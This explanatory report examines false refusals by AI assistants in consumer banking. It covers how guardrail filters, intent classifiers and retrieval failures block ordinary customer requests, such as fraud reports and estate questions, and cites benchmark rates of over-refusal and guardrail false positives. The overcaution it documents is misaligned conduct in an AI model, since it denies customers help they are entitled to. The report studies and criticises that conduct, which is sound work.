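# False refusals by AI assistants in consumer banking: who is harmed, what the law requires and how to set the threshold

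## What a refusal is in a banking assistant, and how false refusals are counted

A banking assistant is a program that answers customers' questions in a bank's app or on its website and, at some banks, also moves money for them. Banks restrict these programs to approved documents, add filters and write rules about subjects that only a licensed person may handle. These measures block requests for a stranger's account balance, but they also block some ordinary questions from customers about their own. A false refusal is a refusal of a request that the assistant could have answered lawfully, safely and correctly. Over-refusal is a pattern of false refusals frequent enough to reduce the service a customer gets.

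In 2022, more than 98 million people, about 37% of the US population, used a bank's chatbot, according to *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 review by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Each of the ten largest US commercial banks had a chatbot.

### Three kinds of assistant

The simplest assistants give a fixed reply when the customer picks from a menu or types a phrase that matches stored keywords. A program that has no rule for a request doesn't refuse it in the ordinary sense, but the effect on the customer can be the same. The CFPB warned that these programs may start handling a disputed transaction only when the customer uses specific words, so a customer who writes "I never bought this" might get a page of frequently asked questions instead.

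A second kind of assistant sorts messages by intent, meaning the customer's purpose. The bank lists common intents, trains a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) on example messages, and attaches a reply or an action to each intent. "My card's gone" and "can't find my Visa anywhere" then get the same response. This method works poorly when a request fits no intent on the list, or fits two.

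The third kind uses a large language model (LLM), which composes its reply from patterns learned in training and text the bank supplies. It handles spelling mistakes, slang and follow-up questions. It can also make things up, which is largely why banks have added checks.

Real products combine these techniques and use them in both customer apps and employee tools. *Fifth Third injects AI into its mobile app* (Crosman, 2026) describes a navigational aid that takes the bank's customers to what they need in fewer steps. Bank of America added generative features to EricaAssist, a tool that works alongside its service employees, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of America Equips Customer Service Reps With Gen AI* (2026). When a tool like EricaAssist fails to answer, an employee sees the failure first and can look elsewhere, but a customer using an app alone doesn't have that help.

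### The path of one message

*Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the design and much of the wording of the LLM assistant at Ryt Bank, a licensed Malaysian bank whose main interface is a conversation. It had more than 50,000 users at the time. Suppose a customer of such a bank writes, "Someone bought shoes with my card and it wasn't me. How do I get the money back?"

1. The message first meets an input guardrail. A guardrail is a filter, separate from the main model, that checks what the customer writes or what the model is about to say. Ryt Bank's compares each message with a list of forbidden categories. One covers theft, fraud and money laundering, and another covers any request for non-public personal data. The customer here is a victim of fraud, and the category as written does not separate victims from thieves, so everything depends on how the filter reads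 the context. A block at this point ends the matter before the system has opened a single document. The filter's instructions also call for a reply that does not reveal internal policies, so the customer may never learn what went wrong.

2. An intent classifier then routes the message to one of six destinations, among them payments, account details and general questions. If the purpose is unclear, the system asks the customer to clarify, which is not a refusal. A message misfiled as off-topic chat, however, may never reach the bank's documents.

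3. For a general question, retrieval comes next. The software rewrites the question so that it makes sense on its own, converts it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and fetches the passages in the bank's documents whose numbers lie closest. A refusal can start here without any rule against the question: the right passage exists, the search misses it, and the model has nothing to work from.

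4. The model writes an answer from those passages. Ryt Bank's instructions forbid information that the passages do not contain and tell the model, if unsure, to give a polite fallback and suggest the app or the help centre. Another line in the same instructions allows general guidance from common financial knowledge. A borderline question could go either way. The model's own safety training can also produce a refusal at this step.

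5. Some systems check the finished answer with an output guardrail. Ryt Bank's published sequence has no separate step for this, but the filters in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), to take a case from outside finance, look for harmful output as well as for forbidden requests. A bank's version might withhold a correct answer because it resembles regulated advice, a personal recommendation that only an authorised or licensed firm or person may give.

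6. The customer gets a reply or a handoff. A handoff passes the customer, with the conversation so far, to a human employee. Ryt Bank's fallback, the suggestion to contact the help centre, is not a handoff in this sense, because the customer has to start again.

Payments go through further checks on balance, transfer limits and money laundering. A payment blocked by one of these checks is not a refusal by the assistant, though the customer may see little difference on a phone screen.

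Small losses add up along this path. If the input guardrail wrongly stops 2% of acceptable messages, retrieval fails for 3% of the rest, and the output guardrail withholds 2% of the finished answers, the share of acceptable requests lost is 1 − (0.98 × 0.97 × 0.98), or 6.8%. Someone in charge of only one stage would see a loss of at most 3%.

### Four outcomes and three rates

A request is either acceptable or not, and the assistant either answers it or refuses. This table illustrates the arithmetic with invented counts for 10,000 messages that pass through one filter.

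| | Answered | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable request | 9,702 | 198 (false refusals) | 9,900 |
| Unacceptable request | 10 (missed violations) | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 9,712 | 288 | 10,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable messages that the filter blocks (198 of 9,900, or 2%). Recall is the share of unacceptable messages that it blocks (90 of 100, or 90%). Precision is the share of blocked messages that are unacceptable (90 of 288, or about 31%).

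So more than two out of three of the filter's blocks are wrong, even though its rates look respectable. This happens because when few customers ask for anything forbidden, even a small share of the acceptable messages outnumbers all the unacceptable ones. On a test set with 1,000 messages of each kind, the same filter would block 900 rightly and 20 wrongly, for a precision of 98%. A vendor could quote that figure in good faith, but it would not predict the filter's precision at a bank. Overall accuracy is not much use either, since it is 97.9% in the table and a filter that blocked nothing would score 99%.

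Many filters estimate the probability of a violation, and the bank chooses the refusal threshold, the probability above which the system refuses. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate and usually lowers recall too.

A request belongs in the table's top row only if the assistant could have answered it both lawfully and correctly. Whether it could have answered correctly depends on what the bank's documents contain. The "Answered" column includes both good and bad answers, so a bank can reduce its count of false refusals to zero by letting its assistant guess.

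### Refusals that do not look like refusals

An explicit refusal states that the assistant cannot or will not help. A soft refusal looks cooperative but withholds what the customer asked for. For example, a customer who asks what a transfer to Poland will cost gets a cheerful paragraph about international transfers and a link to a general help page. In an abstention, the assistant says it doesn't know because it judges that it lacks the information to answer, which is often the right response. *FinRAG-12B* (Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues, 2026) reports abstention rates between 4.3% and 20.2% for different models on banking questions, but the rate alone does not show how many of the questions the models declined to answer had an answer in the documents.

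The systematic study of over-refusal goes back to *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). They wrote 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. They then sorted the replies by hand into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. Meta's Llama 2, running with its original system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation), fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Without the system prompt, it fully refused 14% and partly refused 15.6%, so counting only full refusals would have missed more than half of the false refusals.

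Their categories do not exactly match the ones a bank needs. A reply that only suggested an alternative counted as a full refusal, and one that objected before answering counted as a partial refusal. An objection before the answer is irritating, but the person still gets the answer.

Röttger and colleagues attributed false refusals to lexical overfitting, an oversensitivity to certain words whatever they mean in context. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) then automated the writing of test questions for *OR-Bench*. One language model wrote harmful prompts and rewrote them as harmless ones, and three others voted on whether the results were safe. This process produced 80,000 prompts. In a typical borderline prompt, a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to watch out for. Across 32 models, those that rejected more harmful prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones. The rank correlation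 was 0.89, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly.

The full set is too large to read every reply by hand, so Cui and colleagues searched the replies for stock refusal phrases. They used GPT-4 as a judge on smaller sets. On samples, the two methods differed by 2.4% for one model and 1.2% for another, so phrase-matching worked well enough there. It would probably do worse on a bank's assistant. Ryt Bank, for example, instructs its model to give a polite fallback and to vary its phrasing.

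Later measures try to detect indirect or partial refusals. *OR-Bench* has a classifier that separates direct from indirect refusals, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) counts both as over-refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) grades replies from 1 to 5. A reply gets a 2 if it is hedged and may omit key details, or if it declines the exact request but offers a useful alternative.

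*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) judges whether a reply is a refusal by whether it delivers what the user requested, because models often announce a refusal and then comply, or agree to help and then don't. The study tested 16 models on harmful prompts, where refusing is usually correct, but the rule suits a bank just as well. In 2% of cases, a safety filter blocked the request and only an error came back, which a search for refusal phrases would miss.

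### Why finance is a harder case

On general tests, the newest models hardly over-refuse. Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model from 2023, refused 73% of the *OR-Bench* prompts. In the 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (a safety report that accompanies the model), Anthropic reported over-refusal rates of 0% for the model alone and 0.34% with its consumer app's system prompt. The tests used different prompts, so the results are not strictly comparable, but over-refusal has clearly fallen.

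Those low figures leave out the separate filters that run in production, which can affect refusals far more than the model does. The same system card gives the earlier Claude Fable 5 an over-refusal rate of 0.01% without a system prompt. Yet Anthropic launched that model behind a filter that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. The company deliberately accepted many false positives as a safety margin. In August 2026 it retrained the filter and cut those diversions by about 85%. A bank therefore learns little from a model's excellent score about how often the assistant will wrongly refuse customers once the bank has added its own instructions, documents and filters.

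*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that small models refused more often when prompts invoked legal authority, though one might have expected them to refuse less. Whether a banking context has the same effect is an open question.

Financial firms must also follow rules about what they tell clients. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers capital markets rather than consumer banking, but the problem it describes is familiar to banks. Securities firms must communicate in a fair and balanced way, and their recommendations must suit the client. One general-purpose safety standard accepts financial advice if it comes with a disclaimer, which may not be enough for a regulated firm. In the paper's tests, general-purpose guardrails missed most of the finance-specific risks. The obvious remedy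 is a stricter filter built for finance, but it will also produce false positives.

Other rules penalise banks for failing to help customers, so a bank cannot avoid legal risk by refusing more requests. Banks must by law recognise and deal with customers' disputes, and the CFPB warned that they may break the law when a chatbot fails to do this.

Even so, the published evidence suggests that banks watch wrong answers more closely than false refusals. Ryt Bank tolerates made-up answers in at most 0.5% of high-stakes exchanges, such as transfers, and at most 2% of ordinary questions. Chua and colleagues give neither a limit nor a measured rate for false refusals.

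False refusals are harder to detect than wrong answers, partly because a wrong answer leaves evidence that a customer can screenshot and a reviewer can compare with the bank's price list. The text of a false refusal usually contains no error. To recognize "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" as a mistake, a reviewer has to know what the customer asked, whether the documents contained the answer and whether the law allowed the assistant to give it. Meanwhile, the customer has phoned, guessed or given up. If the bank counts every chat that ends without a human employee as resolved, it counts the customer who gave up as a success.

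Complaints fill only some of this gap. One person told the CFPB that a virtual assistant had kept "sending me in circles" on the day a credit card payment was due, and expected a late fee as a result. A review built on complaints leaves out customers who paid such a fee and said nothing. Banks may not keep the conversations either. Ryt Bank discards messages and system decisions when a session ends, to protect privacy, although it evidently keeps some record, because its published error rate for made-up answers comes from production logs.

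Where records exist, explicit false refusals are easier to find than missed violations. With the invented counts in the table, a reviewer would find all 198 false refusals by reading the 288 refused messages, but would have to search 9,712 answered messages for the 10 missed violations. Soft refusals are harder to find than explicit ones because they are also among the answered messages.

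## How safety filters block ordinary money questions

Some guardrails match words and patterns, some are trained classifiers, and others use a language model to judge text against a written policy. A bank may run several at once, and each type makes different mistakes on money questions.

### Word and pattern rules

A rule-based filter first standardizes the text, for example by converting it to lower case and removing punctuation. It then checks the text against a list of forbidden words, phrases and patterns, such as any run of 16 digits that might be a card number. A match triggers the response the bank has chosen for that rule, which may be a block, a fixed reply or a handoff. The filter doesn't estimate a probability, so the bank has no refusal threshold to adjust and can only add, narrow or delete entries on the list.

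Rules are fast, and staff can see exactly which entry caused a block, but they don't take the rest of the sentence into account. They can block a customer who wants to "kill" a standing order or asks about a "dead" parent's account, or one who types a 16-digit payment reference, which looks just like a card number. They also let through someone who asks how to pay in cash "so nobody asks where it came from", because none of those words is on the list.

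### Trained classifiers

To build a classifier, a developer collects messages, labels each one safe or unsafe (often with a category such as violence or fraud) and trains a model to reproduce the labels on new messages. Some classifiers return a score for each category. Others, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, are language models. They receive a prompt that describes the forbidden categories, followed by the customer's message, and return a label. Gehrmann and colleagues note that a bank can write new categories into the prompt, but the model was trained on the old ones.

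The old safety filter categories come from public chatbots, where few questions are about money and developers have good reason to treat specialised financial advice as a hazard. In a bank's app, almost every message is about money. A classifier's training examples can also affect how it scores different dialects.

Safety filters are a particular problem for fraud victims, who have to describe a scam to report it. The description (a fake website, a security code, a payment to a stranger) shares most of its words with a plan to commit one. The difference is who did what to whom, which a single pronoun can determine. "They got me to move the money" reports a crime, while "How do I get them to move the money" may be a request for help committing one. A bank that replaces its word list with a trained model may still have this problem, because Röttger and colleagues found that chat models are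 also oversensitive to words.

### Language models as judges

A model used as a judge gets its instructions in ordinary language. *FinVault* (2026), a safety test for AI agents that carry out financial tasks, used GPT-OSS-Safeguard as a judge and gave it a custom policy covering six categories of financial risk. These include unauthorised operations, exposure of sensitive data, social engineering (tricking people into giving up access) and fraudulent activities. For each case, the model writes out its reasoning, gives a verdict of safe or unsafe, and lists any rules the case violates.

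*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) uses a more structured routine. The model develops the strongest harmless reading of a message, then the strongest harmful one, and picks the one the text better supports. This ought to help fraud victims, since the model has to take into account the possibility that the writer is describing a crime and not planning one. But the tests used general safety datasets, so they don't show whether the routine would help in a bank.

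Writing out both readings keeps the customer waiting, so Islam and colleagues trained a model to reason internally and write out its reasoning only when asked. Handling one request at a time, it ran about 19 times as fast as the version that writes everything out, with similar accuracy.

Judges fail differently because they apply the policy as the bank wrote it. If the policy does not mention people who report fraud, the model has to infer what the bank meant. It may also lack facts that the bank holds. A judge that receives only the message text cannot identify the person asking about a dead man's account as the executor whose papers the bank approved last week. The judge's written reasons help a reviewer find a badly drafted rule, but Islam and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations do not necessarily reflect how the model reached its decision.

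### Five messages that could set off a filter

These messages are invented illustrations, and the triggers are plausible guesses, not test results.

| Customer's message | Possible trigger | What the customer needs |
|---|---|---|
| "Kill the standing order to my old landlord." | A rule with "kill" on its list of violent words | To cancel a payment |
| "A man from 'your fraud team' rang and I read him the code you texted me. What now?" | A classifier's fraud category: impersonation and a shared security code | To secure the account and report the scam |
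| "How do I hide my savings on the home screen? My ex gets into my phone." | A classifier's fraud or privacy category: hidden money and access to someone's phone | A privacy setting |
| "I sold my car for $12,000 in cash. Do you have to report it if I pay it in?" | A judge's money-laundering rule: a large cash sum and a question about reporting | An explanation of the reporting rule |
| "Dad died last month and I'm his executor. How do I get into his account?" | A judge's rule on other people's data | The steps for dealing with an estate |

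The assistant should decline one version of the last message, a request for the father's balance from someone whose authority the bank has not checked. It can still lawfully explain which documents to send and where. An input guardrail cannot use the answer to tell these cases apart, because it runs before the answer is written. It has to pass or block the whole message.

### What 19 guardrails did with finance requests

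In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how often guardrails get such decisions wrong in eight fields, including finance. For finance, they started from five documents: the 2025 oversight report of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US brokerage firms, and reports from the US Treasury, the OECD, the Alan Turing Institute and the Financial Stability Institute.

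A language model read each document two pages at a time and listed the kinds of misconduct an AI model should refuse to assist, as rules beginning "LLMs should not". For each rule, the model then wrote five requests that broke it and five that complied with it. The unsafe requests were too blatant, so the model reworded only those to sound well-meant while still asking for the same thing.

The paper's safe finance examples are legitimate requests on sensitive subjects and are not deliberately tricky. The model was instructed only to write long, realistic requests that fully complied with the rule. In other fields, it took an unsafe example and changed as little as possible to make it harmless. The paper's general description of its safe examples makes the finance ones sound harder than they are.

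The 19 guardrails came from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Nvidia and several research groups. The table gives the average results for nine of them on the FINRA requests. F1 combines precision and recall in one score: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

| Guardrail | False-positive rate | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 (Meta) | 78.1% | 83.5% | 63.8 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B (Meta) | 47.8% | 47.7% | 48.8 |
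| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 46.3% | 62.3% | 59.7 |
| Bedrock Guardrail (Amazon) | 10.9% | 44.7% | 57.5 |
| Granite Guardian, 3B (IBM) | 6.3% | 79.3% | 85.5 |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 0.7% | 62.7% | 76.7 |
| LLM Guard (running on GPT-4o) | 0.0% | 65.8% | 79.4 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B (Google) | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.7 |
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

Llama Guard 2 caught most of the unsafe requests, mainly because it flagged nearly everything. Llama Guard 3 flagged safe and unsafe requests at the same rate, so on this set a flag was no evidence that a request was unsafe. ShieldGemma and Azure Content Safety flagged no safe requests but caught almost no unsafe ones. The results on the other four documents were similar. Across all five, the false-positive rate ran from 69% to 78% for Llama Guard 2, from 38% to 56% for Llama Guard 4 and from 9% to 15% for Bedrock Guardrail.

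A filter can block many safe requests and still miss many unsafe ones. Given 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe requests like these, Llama Guard 4 would block 463 of the safe ones and allow 377 of the unsafe ones. A bank using it could not fix both problems by moving the refusal threshold. It would need a filter that is better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, and several existed. IBM's Granite Guardian caught almost as many unsafe requests as Llama Guard 2 with less than a tenth of the false positives.

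F1 scores hide much of this overblocking. On a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe requests, a filter that blocked everything would score 66.7, higher than Llama Guard 2, Llama Guard 4 or Bedrock Guardrail scored here. A bank choosing between Llama Guard 2 and Bedrock Guardrail on F1 alone would pick Llama Guard 2, which wrongly flags about seven times as many safe requests.

Kang and colleagues conclude that guardrails in general err towards missing violations, and the FINRA results mostly fit that conclusion. Eleven of the 19 guardrails missed more than half of the unsafe requests. Five, including three of those eleven, wrongly flagged more than 10% of the safe ones. High false-positive rates on finance are therefore a problem with particular products, and testing before buying should help a bank avoid them.

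Results from another field are a poor guide to which products wrongly block finance questions. On social media posts, where the safe examples were hard to classify, Llama Guard 2 had a false-positive rate of only 3% to 7%, depending on the platform, while WildGuard's was 38% to 49%. On finance, Llama Guard 2 had the higher rate. A plausible explanation for the later Llama Guard models' results on finance is that they follow a standard list of hazards that includes specialised advice, which covers much ordinary financial conversation, but Kang and colleagues did not test this.

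A filter's behaviour also changes when it checks the reply along with the request, as an output guardrail does. The study repeated the FINRA test with answers attached, using only requests that the answering model had not refused. The false-positive rate of Aegis Defensive, an Nvidia guardrail, rose from 0.3% to 51.3%, while Bedrock Guardrail's fell from 11.5% to 2.7%. The share of violations that Granite Guardian caught fell from 75.4% to 6.7%. A bank that checks both messages and answers needs to test the filter with and without the answers attached.

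These percentages don't predict what would happen to a bank's customers. A language model wrote the requests, and they are long, whereas a customer on a phone might type six words. Every safe request started from a prohibition, so the set covers far more sensitive subjects than a normal day's messages. Half of the requests are violations, which are rare among real customers. Only the unsafe requests went through the rewording step, so some guardrails may have told the two groups apart partly by style.

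### What happens when a bank widens a filter

Gehrmann and colleagues, most of them at Bloomberg, got much lower false-positive rates from some of the same products. They drew up 14 risk categories for investment firms and their technology suppliers. Some, such as offensive language and personal data, are familiar from general filters. Others are specific to finance, such as "financial services misconduct", which covers market manipulation and the use of non-public information, and "financial services impartiality", which covers advice on what to buy or sell and suggestions of particular brokers.

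The study tested guardrails against these categories using 10,400 messages from exercises in which staff deliberately tried to make financial question-answering systems misbehave. Most messages had labels from at least three trained annotators, and 5,898 counted as unsafe. The study also included 649 ordinary business questions that experts wrote to be within the systems' scope, so a good filter should flag none of them.

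The researchers ran each guardrail first with its original categories and then with a prompt that added the missing finance risks.

| Guardrail | Recall, original | Recall, widened | False positives, original | False positives, widened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 23% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 17% | 22% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 35% | 0.0% | 32.8% |

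With their original prompts, the filters almost never blocked ordinary messages, but they missed between 78% and 93% of the unsafe ones. Widening the prompt did little for most of them. Llama Guard 3's recall rose by one percentage point, while its false positive rate rose by five. ShieldGemma improved most, from catching none of the impartiality violations to catching 73% of them, but it then blocked about a third of the ordinary business questions and still missed nearly two thirds of all violations. "Should I buy SPY today?" is a request for advice about SPY, a fund that tracks large US companies. A filter newly set to block that question may well also block questions about what SPY is. Gehrmann and colleagues suspect that the models' training on their original categories limits how much a new prompt can help.

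Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 0.2% of the ordinary questions in this study and nearly half of the safe FINRA requests in the other. Both results can be right because the two sets of safe messages have little in common. Experts wrote the Bloomberg questions as routine research queries, while each FINRA request was based on a specific kind of wrongdoing. A bank's customers send both kinds of message. A question about opening hours probably won't be flagged, but a report of a forged cheque is closer to the FINRA requests. The average false-positive rate across all messages would therefore look acceptable even if the rate among fraud victims were high.

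A consumer bank should also be careful about copying categories written for investment firms, as Gehrmann and colleagues warn. Their list treats irrelevance as a violation and gives personal relationships as an example of an irrelevant subject. That may work on a trading desk, but retail customers mention divorces, illnesses and deaths when they explain their money problems. A filter that treats those subjects as off-topic would stop some of the people who most need an answer.

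### Filters trained on finance

The alternative to rewriting a prompt is to train a filter on financial examples. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for finance, medicine and law in *EXPGUARD*. The team, from the Korean university KAIST and the Korean online bank KakaoBank, collected 989 financial terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful prompts around them, along with harmless prompts based on the Wikipedia articles. One harmful prompt asks for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in the value assigned to an asset because of its risk, and a filter that hasn't learned this meaning has no basis for flagging the prompt.

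Three language models labelled the examples, and authors with banking experience checked the finance part of the test set. On the finance prompts, the finished filter reached an F1 of 94.1, compared with 84.8 for WildGuard, 74.3 for Llama Guard 3, 2.4 for ShieldGemma and zero for OpenAI's moderation service. These results confirm that general filters miss violations phrased in professional language, and that training on that language helps a great deal.

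Choi and colleagues set out to catch missed harm and report only F1, which does not show how many customers the filter would wrongly block. On a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, an F1 of 94.1 is compatible with a false-positive rate anywhere from 0% to about 12.5%. At the upper end, the filter catches every violation but wrongly blocks one safe prompt for every eight unsafe ones it blocks, a precision of 0.889. The team also discarded examples when no two of the three models agreed on the exact category. This is sensible for training, but it removes some of the ambiguous messages on which a bank's filter is most likely to fail.

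The labels used to train a filter can cause false refusals. One prompt that the team labelled harmful asks how to carry out arbitrage betting, which means placing bets with several bookmakers to profit whatever the result. The team acknowledges in the paper that the practice isn't always illegal, though many bookmakers forbid it. A filter trained on such labels learns to block questions that the law may not require it to block.

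*FinGuard* (2026) presents another specialised filter, trained to detect breaches of financial rules, including lending fraud, money laundering and consumer rights violations. On consumer rights it scored 88.8, against 81.4 for a general model roughly 50 times its size. It could still detect general safety problems in users' messages, with an average F1 of 81.0, compared with 75.6 for Llama Guard 3 and 86.8 for the strict setting of Qwen3Guard, a newer general filter. The consumer-rights category needs particular care at a bank, because a customer complaining about an illegal fee will use much the same words as someone proposing to charge one, and the bank has to answer the complaint.

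### False-positive rates in 2026

Many of the guardrails in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier. *PGuard* (November 2026) gives rates of wrongful blocking for newer ones, on both difficult test questions and real traffic. The best version of the PGuard filter wrongly blocked an average of 6.1% of the harmless questions in *XSTest* and *OR-Bench*. Its other versions blocked between 13.6% and 15.4%, and two rival filters blocked 17.4% and 22.4%.

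The PGuard versions blocked between 3.7% and 5.1% of harmless user messages from real use, and between 2.3% and 2.8% of harmless model replies. Both versions of Qwen3Guard blocked more of the user messages. At the PGuard rates, the input guardrail on a bank's assistant would block about 370 to 505 of every 10,000 acceptable messages a day. If the bank also checked replies, it would lose roughly 6% to 8% of acceptable exchanges in total, assuming the two checks erred independently. The test traffic was general, so a bank's own rates could be higher or lower.

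A filter's false refusal rate also leaves out refusals by the model behind it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counts a false refusal whenever a harmless prompt gets no answer, because the user can't tell which component refused. On its own, the model refused 8% of 100 harmless prompts. With a guard model in front of it, 26% went unanswered.

The worst result came from a safeguard that was just an extra instruction, which blocked nothing itself but primed the model to refuse. With it, the model refused 39% of the same harmless prompts and 86% of a sample of 400 from *OR-Bench*. A bank that adds a few stern lines to its system prompt could therefore cause more false refusals than its filter does, and none of them would appear in the filter's records.

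## Refusals when the bank's documents seem not to hold the answer

A question can pass every filter and still go unanswered because the assistant finds no answer in the bank's documents. Ryt Bank's assistant answers from retrieved passages, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Banks want retrieval because a model's training data ends too early to include this morning's mortgage rate. Without retrieval, the model might quote another bank's fee or last year's fee.

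A model restricted to these passages also needs an instruction for when they don't contain the answer. The prompt for FinRAG-12B, which Katerenchuk and colleagues built for banks, requires the model to answer only from the supplied sources, cite at least one, and reply "I don't know" if none is relevant. The last instruction doesn't cover sources that are relevant but lack the answer. For example, a passage about mortgage repayments is relevant to a question about the charge for paying a mortgage off early, even if it never mentions the charge.

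According to *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), abstention is right when the answer isn't in the documents or the question is ambiguous. In one of its examples, a model should have abstained when asked how much a company had raised in December 2018. The model had passages about 2018 but none about fundraising, and it replied that the company had raised nothing. A bank's assistant could likewise find no mention of an early repayment charge and tell the customer that there is none.

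### Where the answer gets lost

Suppose a customer asks, "What do you charge if I pay my mortgage off early?" and the assistant replies that it doesn't know. The document with the answer may be missing, the search may have missed it, or the search may have found it but the model failed to identify the answer. The customer sees the same reply in all three cases, but the bank has a different problem to fix in each.

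A document can be missing from the assistant's index even though customers can read it. Some pages on the National Bank of Egypt's website load their content only when a browser runs the page's code, so an ordinary download comes back nearly empty. Rayyan, Abdelmonem and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Gated Bilingual RAG for Reliable Consumer Banking Search*, had to open such pages in a browser to capture the text. An assistant without the page is right to abstain, so this is not a false refusal, but the customer still gets no answer. Banks may find these gaps only when customers ask about the missing information. Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024), in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, concluded from three projects outside finance that developers can validate such a system only in operation.

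Search can miss a document because customers describe what they need, while banks write about products. Rayyan and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for "a card for travel" when the relevant page describes a particular credit card. They tested 210 Arabic and English questions, each with a known correct page. A search that combined keywords and meaning put the correct page in its top five results for 70% of the questions. An improved version that also used the customer's likely purpose did so for 81%. That figure is probably too high, since the questions were paraphrases of 22 reference questions that had also shaped some of the search rules.

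A missed page doesn't always lead to a refusal. The improved system withholds an answer if its confidence score falls below 0.42 or if the top result seems to belong to the wrong banking service. This check stopped only 6 of 220 questions, although the search had missed the expected page for 39, so at least 33 questions passed the check without that page. Another page may have held the answer, but if not, the customer could have received a wrong one. Rayyan and colleagues did not check whether the six abstentions were correct.

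Even when search finds the right document, it can miss relevant passages, as Kobeissi and Langlais (2026) found with long regulatory documents in *Measuring and Closing the Retrieval Gap in Financial Question Answering*. In *Assessing RAG System Capabilities on Financial Documents*, Lithgow-Serrano, Kletz and colleagues (2025) tested four RAG designs on 46 documents from the Swiss bank UBS. The leading systems reached an accuracy of 0.91 on factual extraction but only 0.44 when the answer drew on several documents. A question about the full cost of a transfer abroad is an example if the fee is on one page and the exchange-rate margin on another. *Retrieval Enhancements for RAG* (2026), a study of a customer-support chatbot in live use, found that better search brought more of the right passages into the top ten results and improved the replies.

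Sometimes the model is given the right passage and still declines to answer. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game Minecraft, whose dated wiki pages let it separate facts a model could have learned in training from facts added later. One question asked which creature would make a cave spider run away. The top passage stated that cave spiders "are scared of armadillos", yet Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash replied that the context did not contain the answer. With its reasoning mode off, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined about 21% of the answerable questions. Nearly all the other models declined fewer than 5%, so the choice of model matters a great deal. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) also reports wide differences. Claude Sonnet 4 declined most often despite having enough information, at 25.9%, followed by Llama 3.1 8B at 21.3%.

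Instructing a model to use only the supplied passages also causes refusals. In a smaller test, Thakur and colleagues gave models one passage per question. With a strict instruction to answer only from it, the models declined 33% to 78% of the answerable questions, compared with 5% to 19% when they could also use their own knowledge. Many of the extra refusals correctly followed the instruction, because the passage was the right one for only 46% of those questions. A bank can't solve this by dropping the instruction, because a model's general knowledge is enough to explain what an early repayment charge is, but not what this bank charges.

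To tell these faults apart, a reviewer needs a record of the passages the model received as well as the conversation. If the answer is in those passages, the model failed to recognise it. If it is elsewhere in the index, the search missed it. If it isn't in the index, someone has to add or write the document.

### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Researchers have usually worried more about guessing than about false refusals. *Sufficient Context* (2024) reports that models often made up an answer when the passages they were given did not contain enough information. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025), telling models to refuse more raised their refusal rate but did not make them better at choosing which questions to refuse.

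Katerenchuk and colleagues tried to teach the distinction by training Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, on 98,648 examples. Of these, 17,795 came from real banking conversations and taught the model to refuse. Each of these refusal examples paired a customer's question with passages on the right topic that lacked the answer, and gave "I don't know" as the correct reply.

A model trained on too few of these examples keeps guessing, while too many make it refuse questions it could answer. The team tried proportions from 10% to 30% in steps of two percentage points and chose 22%. Above 26%, the share of answerable questions that got an answer fell sharply. The paper calls this share recall, which is different from a filter's recall. The team did not publish the results for each setting, so another developer can't tell how much worse the model did at proportions above or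 below 22%.

The paper describes the refusal examples as 22% of the training mixture, but those 17,795 examples make up 18% of the 98,648 total. They equal 22% of the 80,853 non-refusal examples. A developer who took the description literally would need about 22,800 refusal examples, or 28% of the non-refusal examples. If the team also calculated its other settings as a share of the non-refusal examples, 28% is past the point where the model began refusing too much.

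The refusal examples were also concentrated late in training. The model first trained on 60,354 examples, based on public data, that taught it to answer with citations. It then trained on 38,294 more, almost half of which taught refusal. A single percentage for the whole data set leaves out this order, and the team's experiments show that the order matters.

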